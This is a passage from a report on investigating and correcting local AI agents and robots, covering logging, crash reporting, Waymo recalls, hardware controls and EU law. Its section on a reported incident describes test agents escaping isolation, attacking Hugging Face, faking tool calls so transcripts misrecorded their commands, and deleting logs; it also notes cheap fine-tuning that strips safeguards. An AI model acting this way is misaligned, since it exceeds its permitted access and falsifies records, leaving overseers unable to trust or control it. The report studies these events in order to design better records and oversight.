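Recorded times show the order of events across devices only if the clocks agree. If a person presses stop on a phone at 14:03:07.2 and the robot records a movement at 14:03:07.6, a half-second difference between the two devices' clocks makes it impossible to tell whether the robot moved before or after it received the command.

An investigator who has the build, settings and inputs can also rerun the model. In the tax example, they could remove the suspicious email and see whether the agent still sends the file. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Only the provider can allow a rerun of a hosted model. An open-weight model is easier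 to rerun, because anyone who knows the hash can look for the same file and run it.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it preserves | Who controls it | Storage and privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local log | Whatever the software writes down, until someone deletes it | The device's owner, and any agent that can reach the file | Small for text, but one file may hold every document the agent read |
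| Tamper-evident log | The same, plus evidence of later changes | The owner keeps the log and an outsider keeps short codes | Almost nothing extra |
| Event recorder | The minutes around a trigger, such as a collision | Usually the maker, who chooses the trigger | Small and fixed, with little footage of daily life |
| Telemetry | What the maker chose to collect, even if the device is destroyed | The maker | Needs a network and storage elsewhere, and lets the maker see into homes |

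Storing full logs is hardly a problem for an agent on a laptop. If the agent reads and writes a million tokens a day, at about four characters each, the log grows by 4 MB a day, or 1.5 GB a year.

A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

where H is the function that computes the hash. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. Since the owner could recompute them all, the device also sends its latest hash to an outside party, for example every hour. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a year of hourly hashes takes up 280 KB, and the outsider can't read the log from them. The owner can still rewrite the last hour or destroy the whole log, but the outsider can then prove that a log existed. The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

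### How much a robot would have to store

Suppose a robot has four cameras and 30 joints, works eight hours a day, and produces a new chunk of movement every 1.6 seconds. With 4 bytes per number, a full record of one day comes to about 74 GB:

| Data | Assumption | GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Four cameras at 4 megabits per second each | 57.6 |
| Pictures the model received | Four uncompressed pictures of 224 × 224 pixels per chunk | 10.8 |
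| Joint readings | Three numbers per joint, 500 times a second | 5.2 |
| Proposed movements | 50 steps per chunk | 0.1 |

The uncompressed pictures the model received are the best evidence of why it chose a movement, because rerunning the model requires exactly the same input. The video is better evidence of what happened, since it also shows events between those pictures, such as a hand coming into view.

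Thirty days of this data would fill 2.2 TB. Sending it all to the maker in real time would take about 20 megabits per second throughout the working day, which is more than many home connections can upload.

An event recorder that keeps only the last ten minutes needs 1.5 GB. When the robot hits something or a person presses stop, the recorder copies those ten minutes to protected storage. Twenty saved events take only about 31 GB.

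However, this loses the record of every incident that nobody notices in time. For example, when a care robot hands a patient the wrong tablets, it doesn't collide with anything and nobody presses stop. By the time a nurse counts the boxes that evening, the recorder has overwritten the footage dozens of times.

The robot could keep the bulky data for ten minutes and the compact data for a month. Thirty days of proposed movements and joint readings, with the readings reduced to 50 a second, take about 19 GB. The spoken or written commands would add very little to that. The nurse could learn from the movement and joint data when the hand closed and where on the shelf, but not what was printed on the box.

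### What OpenAI's records made possible

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to exploit security flaws. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

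OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a software store that the agents had turned into a message board. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had created each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

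The records still had faults. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and resets had wiped small pieces. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out better fakes. This is a strong reason to have something outside the agent's reach, such as the operating system or the mail server, record the actions the agent takes.

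Some agents also tried to delete log files inside their own sandboxes, but the record survived because the authoritative copy was kept elsewhere. On a private laptop, the log file the agent can reach may be the only copy.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 over six days. The agents made mistakes, which the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

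OpenAI had the data but did not act in time. It writes in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning its network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same account in its investigation, so identifying the attacker took both companies' records.

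### The same attack from private machines

Four days before that match, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described what the company, the victim of the attack, had learned on its own. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attacker's steps and list the credentials involved from a log of more than 17,000 events. It didn't know which model had carried out the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline, according to which Hugging Face recovered some of its best evidence, about 17,600 actions, from logs on a sandbox the agents had used and left behind.

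If the agents had run on private machines, investigators would have had roughly this much evidence, plus traces at the other online services involved. They would have had no record of the agents' prompts or reasoning and no reliable count of the agents. They might never have learned whether a person had ordered the attack.

They could also have misjudged the motive. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Better protection for the solutions therefore wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

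A laptop could not run 1,200 agents of this kind, so an attack of that size would probably need rented or hijacked servers, whose owners might have bills or network logs. A fraud by a single agent running at home would leave fewer records.

### What outsiders can observe of local use

Researchers depend on indirect signs of everyday local use, such as the number of model servers that people have left open to the internet. Ollama, a program for running models locally, accepts requests only from its own computer unless the user changes a setting. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama machines that anyone could reach.

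That figure leaves out everyone who kept the default setting. It also overstates how many servers were open at any one time, because 36 percent of the machines appeared only once and 13 percent produced nearly 76 percent of the observations. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent of the machines, depending on the method.

About 48 percent of the machines listed tool calling as a capability. In Ollama, this label means only that the model can write tool calls, though SentinelLABS treats it as a sign that the machines can act on other software. The scan couldn't distinguish a machine with a terminal and a mail account attached from one with no tools. The researchers also found 201 machines with standing instructions to drop safeguards, and there may be more, because the instructions on many servers weren't visible.

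The scan is more informative about which builds people run. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M was on 48 percent of the machines. Kaya and Kadadekar found little change in refusals in that format, which is mildly reassuring. Because the format is so common, testers with a limited budget could start there.

Other signs have different gaps:

- Download counts cover people whose machines a scan can't reach, but they remain a rough measure of use.
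- Malware samples can show that criminals have built a model into a program, or have a program call one. They include only programs that somebody caught, and a fraudulent email written by a local model contains no trace of the model.
- User surveys can ask what people do with their models. Fraudsters have no reason to answer honestly, and honest users may not know that their "local" agent sends some turns to a hosted model.

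None of these methods can measure how often local agents cause harm. For that, someone has to report the harm.

### How US crash reporting works

The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, is a working example of compulsory reporting. It applies to manufacturers and operators of self-driving cars and of cars with "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA says the current version took effect on 16 June 2025.

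A company must report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or an airbag opened, if the system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The 30-second window keeps crashes in the data when the system handed control back just before the impact. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash.

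In 2021 the order required a report one day after a serious crash and another after ten days. NHTSA (2021) explained that the first allowed a quick follow-up and the second gave the company time to gather details. The order also required companies to report lesser crashes monthly, by the 15th of the following month, according to FleetOwner. NHTSA later decided to accept a single report after five days for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing or an airbag opened. A similar rule for robots would also need to make owners save the recording immediately, because a recorder that keeps only the last ten minutes would overwrite the evidence well before a five-day deadline.

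NHTSA uses the data to publish crash counts by type of system and to follow up individual crashes. But the data can be misleading. NHTSA says companies have reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones and the reverse, and that later versions of a report can replace earlier ones. A company also has to learn of a crash before it can report it, so one whose cars send back a lot of data may look worse than one whose cars send none.

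The larger weakness is that crash counts don't account for distance driven. Suppose one company's cars have 40 crashes in 20 million kilometres and another's have 10 in 2 million. The second company reports fewer crashes, but its cars crash 5 times per million kilometres, compared with 2 for the first.

A driverless car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything sets off none of the triggers above. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency services.

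More complete data may take a while. In June, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, the US transport secretary asked Congress for national data-sharing, which could supply the missing data if it included distances driven.

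### Reporting for robots and software agents

General rules already require some incidents to be reported. US employers must report a worker's death within 8 hours and a hospitalization within 24, whether a humanoid robot or a forklift caused it. That rule doesn't cover a child hurt by a robot at home. The EU's duty to report serious incidents normally doesn't apply to models small enough to run on a laptop.

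For software agents, much of the public evidence comes from people like Yue who describe their own accidents, and from databases that list security flaws whether or not anyone was harmed.

A reporting rule for agents would have to define which events must be reported. It could cover actions that nobody approved, that can't be undone, and that cause someone to lose money or data. A company could report such events on its employees' laptops. At home, agent software could offer to prepare a report and let the user remove private details before sending it. Users would leave many incidents unreported, but a few hundred reports of the same fault would still alert the software's maker.

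Injury figures for AI-driven robots, like crash counts, are hard to interpret. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) mentions several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but gives no rates. A rise could mean that the robots are more dangerous, that more hours were worked, or that people strained themselves to keep up with a machine. To distinguish these causes, a report needs to give the hours that robots worked near people and how each injury happened.

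A single site can't learn much from its own record. Suppose 100 robots each work 2,000 hours in a year and nobody gets hurt. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injuries per 200,000 hours. If people doing the same work normally had two injuries in that many hours, the clean year wouldn't show that the robots were safer. The ability to pool results from many sites is therefore one of the best arguments for compulsory reporting, as long as the reports include hours worked. Pooling would also help makers notice faults that justify a recall.

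### Privacy, and records that stay on the device

Anyone who recommends more recording has to consider the data that some robots already send to outside servers. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes research on the Unitree G1, the humanoid that Chen and colleagues used. According to that research, the robot sent sensor and status data to servers in China every five minutes without its operator's knowledge. The data may have included sound, video and maps of the surroundings. Recorded Future sells security services and is relaying other people's findings, so the details deserve some caution.

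The same article describes an undocumented access route in the Go1, an older Unitree robot, that could have let strangers watch its live camera feed without logging in. So a connection that a maker uses to collect evidence can also let an intruder see inside the home.

Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot's mobility and many sensors make unauthorised data collection a bigger concern than with fixed cameras. A visitor can avoid a fixed camera by staying out of the room, but a robot may follow them. On a lawyer's laptop, a complete log would gather confidential documents into one file that a thief or an opponent in court could search. Many people run models locally to avoid this kind of exposure, so compulsory telemetry would remove their main reason for doing so.

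A better arrangement for robots is to keep the recording on the device until there is an incident. It could work like this:

1. The robot encrypts its recordings and overwrites them after ten minutes.
2. A collision, a stop command or the owner's request saves the last ten minutes.
3. The robot sends only a hash of the saved file to an outside party.
4. Opening the file takes two keys, one held by the owner and one by an independent investigator.
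5. The robot erases the file after an agreed period if nobody has made a claim.

This design prevents the maker from browsing recordings of people's homes, and nobody can alter a saved recording unnoticed. But a fire can destroy the only copy unless the robot also sends the encrypted file elsewhere, which some owners won't want even if nobody can read it with one key. An owner who caused the accident may refuse to hand over the key, though a court could deal with that. The recording may also show a guest or a patient who never agreed to it. The maker still writes the software that controls when the robot saves a recording, so an outsider should test it by staging collisions.

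The owner can also limit how much an investigator sees by having a local model pick out the relevant entries. Hugging Face analysed its attack log in a similar way. It first tried hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, so the credentials in the log never left the company. A local model may make mistakes, as AI agents did for Wijk and colleagues, so the investigator should be able to check the selection against the sealed original if the parties disagree.

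The makers of a locked phone or a closed robot could build in logging, and the robot identifiers proposed in China would make it easier to match a recording to a machine. On a company laptop, the administrator could require logging. On a private laptop with an open-weight agent, the owner can switch it off. Careful owners have a reason to leave it on, because a log helps them restore files and show that they didn't send a message themselves. Fraudsters have no such reason, so investigators have to rely on records held by the mail provider, the bank and the victim.

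## Correcting or withdrawing a model after release

After an investigation finds the cause of an accident, someone has to fix every other copy of the model that could do the same thing. How many copies they can reach depends mainly on who controls the devices.

Suppose testers find that a model too readily follows instructions planted in emails. The maker of a locked phone can train a corrected model and send it in a system update. If part of the assistant runs on servers, the maker can replace that part the same day. The maker of a closed robot can also send an update, but a robot that works offline keeps the old model until it connects or a technician installs the new one from a memory stick.

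The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Nobody can recall the copies on private laptops, or even list them. The correction doesn't pass to derivatives either. People who quantized the old version have to quantize the new one, and people who fine-tuned it have to repeat the training. Many of them have probably lost interest in their versions.

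A laptop agent's software is often easier to fix than its model. The software's maker can add a check at the action interface, such as a rule that holds every email with an attachment until the owner approves it. The check works with any model, including a fine-tuned model that is no longer maintained, but only if the owner installs the update and leaves the check on.

### From a confirmed fault to a repaired fleet

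Suppose a household robot sometimes closes its hand too early when someone passes it a cup, and pinches their fingers. A careful maker would proceed roughly like this:

1. **Confirm the fault.** The maker reruns the model on the saved camera pictures and checks whether other versions and other robot bodies do the same.
2. **Restrict the affected function.** A small settings change can stop the robots from taking objects out of people's hands while they go on doing everything else. It needs no new model, so it can go out within hours.
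3. **Test the fix.** The corrected model has to repeat the earlier tests, because retraining may have changed other behaviour.
4. **Release it in stages.** The maker sends the update to 1 percent of the robots, then to 10 percent, then to all of them.
5. **Measure uptake.** The maker compares the number of updated robots with the number sold.
6. **Keep a way back.** Each robot stores the previous version in case the new one fails. The restriction has to stay on after a return to the old model, which still has the fault.
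7. **Tell owners.** They need to know what went wrong, which version fixes it and how to check which one they have.

An attacker could reinstall an older version of a model to bring back a known weakness, so the device should accept an older version only if the maker has signed it for rollback. For software agents, the notice to owners should also describe what damage to look for. An update can stop an agent from deleting the wrong emails, but the owner still has to find out which ones are missing.

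### How many devices stay exposed after a month

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 devices, and 5,000 of them never connect. Each week, 40 percent of the other devices that still have the old version install the new one. After n weeks, the number still exposed is

95,000 × 0.6ⁿ + 5,000.

The table compares this with a staged release, in which the maker offers the update to 1 percent of the connecting devices in the first week, 10 percent in the second and all of them from the third.

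| Weeks since release | Exposed if everyone gets it at once | Exposed with stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 99,620 |
| 2 | 39,200 | 95,972 |
| 3 | 25,520 | 59,583 |
| 4 | 17,312 | 37,750 |
| 12 | 5,207 | 5,550 |

Releasing an update in stages more than doubles the number of exposed devices after a month, but it limits the damage if the update is bad. If the new version disables 1 device in 200, it will disable about two of the 380 devices that install it in the first stage, with an 85 percent chance of disabling at least one. Without stages, it would disable about 190 devices in the first week.

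The early restriction makes this delay much easier to accept. If the settings change reaches 90 percent of the connecting devices within a day, only 14,500 devices remain exposed while the maker tests the fix. An unstaged update leaves more than that exposed after a month.

The figures also show that a maker who counts only the devices that ever connect would wrongly consider the job finished. Twelve weeks after an unstaged release, 99.8 percent of those devices have the new version, but more than 5,000 faulty devices are still in use or in storage.

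A robot could limit this problem by switching off its riskier functions if it hasn't checked for updates in 30 days. A farmer without a reliable connection would then lose those functions even if nothing was wrong with the robot, so the maker should also let owners load updates from a memory stick.

### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost none of these uptake problems. It owns and operates its cars, so it can update all of them or take them off the road. In the United States, a recall can consist entirely of a software update, and Waymo made several such recalls in 2025 and 2026.

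| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Waymo's response | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gates and chains (recall of May 2025) | 1,212 | Software update in November 2024 | Waymo said the update had resolved it |
| Passing stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Software update on 17 November 2025 | Yes |
| Driving into flooded roads (April 2026) | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions on the day of the incident | Yes |
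| Entering closed freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | No freeway driving until Waymo had a fix | Unclear |

A recall date is a poor guide to when a repair took place. In the case of the gates and chains, the recall came six months after the update, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

The cars often slowed or stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove on while it was still unloading, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault. Waymo said it believed its update made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had made updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could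 ensure that the cars obeyed the law. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining further incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the update was almost a year long. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is also weak evidence, since someone has to witness a violation before the police can issue a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

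The flood recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) notes that Waymo could do this without notifying any owners. In May, another empty car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta for about an hour. Waymo said, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*, that the street had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert. A restriction that depends on outside warnings fails when the warning is late, so Waymo resorted to suspending service in the city.

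In November robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco during heavy rain, and Waymo suspended service there too. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that seemingly could not or would not drive through water. If the earlier repair made the cars this cautious, Waymo had replaced one hazard with another, but Engadget doesn't establish the cause.

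The construction-zone recall followed at least 13 incidents, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo had restricted freeway driving the month before the recall. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew them from freeways everywhere. Engadget doesn't say whether construction zones were the reason.

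Even after every device has the fix, a maker's inquiry should stay open until the repaired devices have met the dangerous situation often enough to show that the failure rate has fallen. A household robot's maker will see far fewer of those encounters than Waymo does.

### What can still be done about open weights

A developer has the most control before publishing the weights. In a *staged release*, it first offers the model as a hosted service, then gives the weights to selected testers, and publishes them only if no serious fault appears. The testers need enough time to compress and fine-tune the model, since those changes can weaken its refusals. But any tester could leak the weights. If 100 testers each have an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent.

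A hosting site can remove a model's files, which stops most casual downloads, and it can block exact copies by their hash. But a copy at another bit width has a different hash, and anyone who kept the model can upload it elsewhere. Removal can also take down any warning about the model, so the site would do better to delete the files but keep the page, with a description of the fault and a link to the corrected version.

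Licences can require users to stop using a faulty version. A company with lawyers will probably comply. Enforcing the licence against a private user is much harder, because the developer first has to find out who is running the model. A developer that includes such a condition might also lose the EU's exemption for open-source models.

An app store can also remove an app that contains a faulty model. This matters more on a locked phone, where the store is the main source of apps, than on a laptop, whose owner can install agent software from any website.

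Warnings may be the most useful of these measures for accidental faults. Agent software could carry a list of hashes of faulty builds and alert the owner if it loads a build on the list. The list would work offline but would be only as recent as its last update. Most owners don't want an agent that deletes their files, so they have a good reason to switch.

None of these measures works against someone who chose the model because of its fault. For example, a fraudster who wants a model that never refuses will ignore the warning, break the licence and keep the file.

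### Controls built into chips

Some researchers therefore want to enforce rules in the hardware that runs the model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari rated a mechanism "near-term" if engineers could build it without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if the idea was plausible but had no working prototype.

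In *attestation*, a chip in a device gives a signed report of the device's state. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and the chip computes hashes of the software as the device starts. A server later sends a random number, and the chip signs this number and the hashes. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list. Because the number is new each time, the device can't reuse an old report.

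With an *expiring licence*, the chip needs a new signed certificate at regular intervals. In one design Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at only 1 percent of its normal performance. If licences last 30 days, someone who loses permission can keep using the chip at normal performance for up to 30 days, and for 15 on average.

A *location check* measures how long the chip takes to answer a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so

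distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's response reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a nearby chip can also respond slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

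*Throttling* slows the chip down when a trusted authority sends a signal. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated this on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Language models first process the prompt and then generate the answer token by token. Cutting the L2 cache, part of the chip's fast memory, to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of prompt processing by 80 percent but hardly affected generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed generation instead. The controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra storage elements, which is negligible on such a chip.

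Here is how the four would work in the two cases that are hardest to supervise:

| Control | Ansari's rating in April | Open-weight agent on a laptop | Robot that works offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term with existing commercial hardware; requires R&D to withstand serious attackers | Can identify a known build, but a clinic's private fine-tune looks as unfamiliar as a criminal's | Can show an inspector which build is on board, but sends no report until it connects |
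| Expiring licence | Requires R&D | May disable the owner's games and video editing along with the model | Stops or slows in the field unless someone brings a new licence |
| Location check | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware | Shows roughly where the laptop is, but not what it does | Can't answer the server |
| Throttling | Requires R&D for remote slowdown in general | Delays an attack without preventing it | Can't receive the signal |

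An 80 percent cut in speed makes a task take five times as long. A fraudulent email that took 15 seconds to write would take 75, which would hardly matter to the sender. The delay would matter more in the telephone scam in Puri's simulations, because the victim expects an answer within a second or two. If the model needs five seconds or more, the call becomes much less convincing.

Throttling a moving robot could be dangerous. If its model normally takes 250 milliseconds per cycle, slowing it to a fifth of its normal speed raises that to 1.25 seconds. A robot and a person approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second would get another 2.6 metres closer in the extra second. The robot would have to reach a safe state before its chip slowed down.

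Attestation seems the most practical of the four. A mail provider could demand a report before it lets an agent send messages, and a factory inspector could confirm that a robot has the corrected model. But a fraudster can write the messages on one laptop and send them by hand from another, so attestation protects only against agents that use the service directly.

### What the feasibility studies leave out

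Ansari's second study, *Beyond Training* (September 2026), appears more encouraging. Ansari rated 20 ways to supervise models in use, such as output filters, rate limits and off-switches. For 15 of them, at least one major company already has the basic technology in production. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two, so the ratings are fairly consistent.

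However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which supply hosted models. Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate it separately. Ansari's ratings are also based on the assumption that the *deployer*, the party that runs the model for others, cooperates. On a private laptop, the user is also the deployer and can switch off the filter. Ansari adds that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, but controls outside it can persist. For example, a mail provider's sending limit would still apply.

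The April study has a related weakness for local models, because most of its examples are data-centre chips. Ansari reports that the security features on Nvidia's H100 don't protect the processor against physical attack. A well-funded group could use commercially available tools to disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a licence. Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker can't alter the hardware. Few laptop owners would attempt such an attack, but if a software flaw were easy to exploit, the method could spread to all of them.

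New controls also don't affect hardware already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. Laptops might take longer. If people replace them every six years at a steady rate, a third would still lack the control four years after the first laptops with it went on sale. Those older machines would also run better models each year.

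Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, propose a census of existing data-centre chips and hope to recall some for refitting. They expect consumer graphics cards to be exempt, even though the leading ones aren't dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. Recalling cards people already own would probably be impractical, so restrictions on new ones would barely hamper criminals. As a cheap partial measure, they suggest encouraging makers to sell more limited devices, like games consoles that make it hard to run other software.

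They also argue that criminals with consumer graphics cards would pose little threat because the weights of powerful models would stay on protected chips. That argument doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

Remote disablement also faces a political obstacle, because whoever can withhold licences can disable computers in other countries. Ansari rates it as politically speculative for that reason. For local models, hardware controls would therefore add most to locked phones and closed robots, where the maker already has considerable control.

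### The dispute over restricting weights

If nobody can recall a model and chips can't enforce much, the remaining option is to withhold the weights. The main argument for doing so is that publication is irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds the weights while the danger is uncertain can still publish them later.

This argument rests on solid evidence that copies persist and safeguards are easy to remove. Even Gomes (2026), who opposes simple restriction, cites in *The Open-Weight Paradox* a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes. There is much less evidence of how much harm published weights have caused. Sokhansanj cites a study in which older local models wrote election disinformation that passed for human writing in more than half of cases, but the study tested the models' ability and didn't track actual use.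 Sokhansanj also describes a real case in which a Russian-backed propaganda outlet increased its daily output 2.4-fold, but it used GPT-3, a hosted model rather than one with published weights.

The best-supported argument against restriction is the value of independent scrutiny. Kaya and Kadadekar, for example, could test how compression affects refusals only because they had the weights. A developer could instead give vetted researchers private access, but it would then decide who gets to scrutinize its model.

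The privacy benefit is also real, but it comes more from running a model locally than from open weights. Even a closed model on a locked phone can keep a patient's records on the device. Open weights also let users inspect and adapt the model, and keep it when the supplier ends support.

The evidence on competition is indirect. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. Open weights let people elsewhere run and adapt models they couldn't have trained. This shows why they want access but doesn't measure how much open models weaken the largest companies.

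Gomes also argues that restrictions lead people to use AI in secret, and offers two main pieces of evidence. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors. Both show that people evade restrictions on AI, but neither concerns withheld weights. The survey counted suspicions as well as evidence, and it covered public tools, many of which are hosted and keep logs. The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

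Withholding a model's weights doesn't stop people from fine-tuning it if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service weakened the model's safeguards with only ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. But the provider of such a service still has a chance to intervene.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people could use instead. Gomes expects less hidden use if governments pair restriction with affordable access to monitored models, though some users will still want to avoid monitoring. Withholding an ordinary laptop model would prevent little harm if people can download several similar ones, and researchers would lose access. The case for waiting is much stronger for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. If the lag of 6 to 12 months reported by Epoch AI still holds, a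 delay might last less than a year, but banks, mail providers and software makers could use that time to strengthen defences that don't depend on controlling the model.

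## Applying the law to makers, modifiers and users

A government can hold a company responsible for what the company builds with an open model, even though it can't recall the model from people's laptops. Most of the law the government would use predates AI-driven robots and covers machines, consumer products, software security or compensation for injuries.

Suppose a small French company buys a two-armed, wheeled robot body from a Chinese supplier. The company downloads an open vision-language-action model (VLA), fine-tunes it on kitchen work and starts selling the finished robot under its own name in April 2027. In June, one of these robots swings an arm sideways while unloading a dishwasher and breaks a guest's wrist.

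Four sets of EU rules matter most, and they start at different times:

| EU rules | When they apply | For a robot first sold in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Apply in full, if the robot counts as machinery |
| AI requirements to be added to that Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Probably not in force yet |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Only the reporting duties |
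| Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Apply through national law |

### Is a home robot a machine?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and one that unloads dishwashers could well be a household appliance. If it is, the safety requirements for radio equipment and the general rules for consumer products would apply instead.

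The same robot would be machinery if a care home bought it. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade magazine's buyers' guide, advises companies to define exactly where and with whom a robot will work before they talk to a manufacturer, because the applicable rules depend on the robot's use. Suppose the French company also sells to care homes and follows the Machinery Regulation for every robot.

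### Who had to test the robot

The manufacturer must assess and reduce the risks and declare that the robot meets the safety requirements. Under the Regulation, anyone who has a machine made and sells it under their own name counts as its manufacturer. The French company therefore has these duties, even though it neither built the arm nor trained the original model.

The body's supplier may have duties too. A body that lacks only the software for a use its supplier foresaw already counts as machinery. If the body can't do any specific job by itself and the supplier sells it only to be built into other machines, it is "partly completed machinery", and the supplier has fewer duties. The VLA's developer has no duties under this Regulation, because a file that outputs movements is neither a machine nor a safety component.

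According to Perlo and colleagues, a machine covered by the Regulation must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This requirement fits general-purpose robots badly, because a maker that advertises a robot as able to do anything in the house has barely defined its task. The maker could comply by listing the jobs and rooms it has tested and blocking the robot from all others.

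### Which learned models need an outside assessment

The European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists six categories of machinery that an independent body has to assess before sale. Two of them involve machine learning, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. Both cover only systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. When such a system is built into a robot, the independent body assesses only that system, not the whole robot.

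A safety function helps protect against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. If the French company uses a learned camera system to stop the arm when someone comes close, the system has a safety function and may need a third-party assessment. The VLA that swung the arm has no safety function, because choosing how to pick up a plate isn't a protective measure. Third-party assessment therefore doesn't cover a learned model without a safety function, even if that model chooses every movement.

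This gives makers a reason to rely on light curtains and fixed limits on speed and force, which don't fall into these two categories. For hazards that these safeguards can't detect, such as a flammable can on a hot stove, safety still depends on the VLA, which no outsider has to check.

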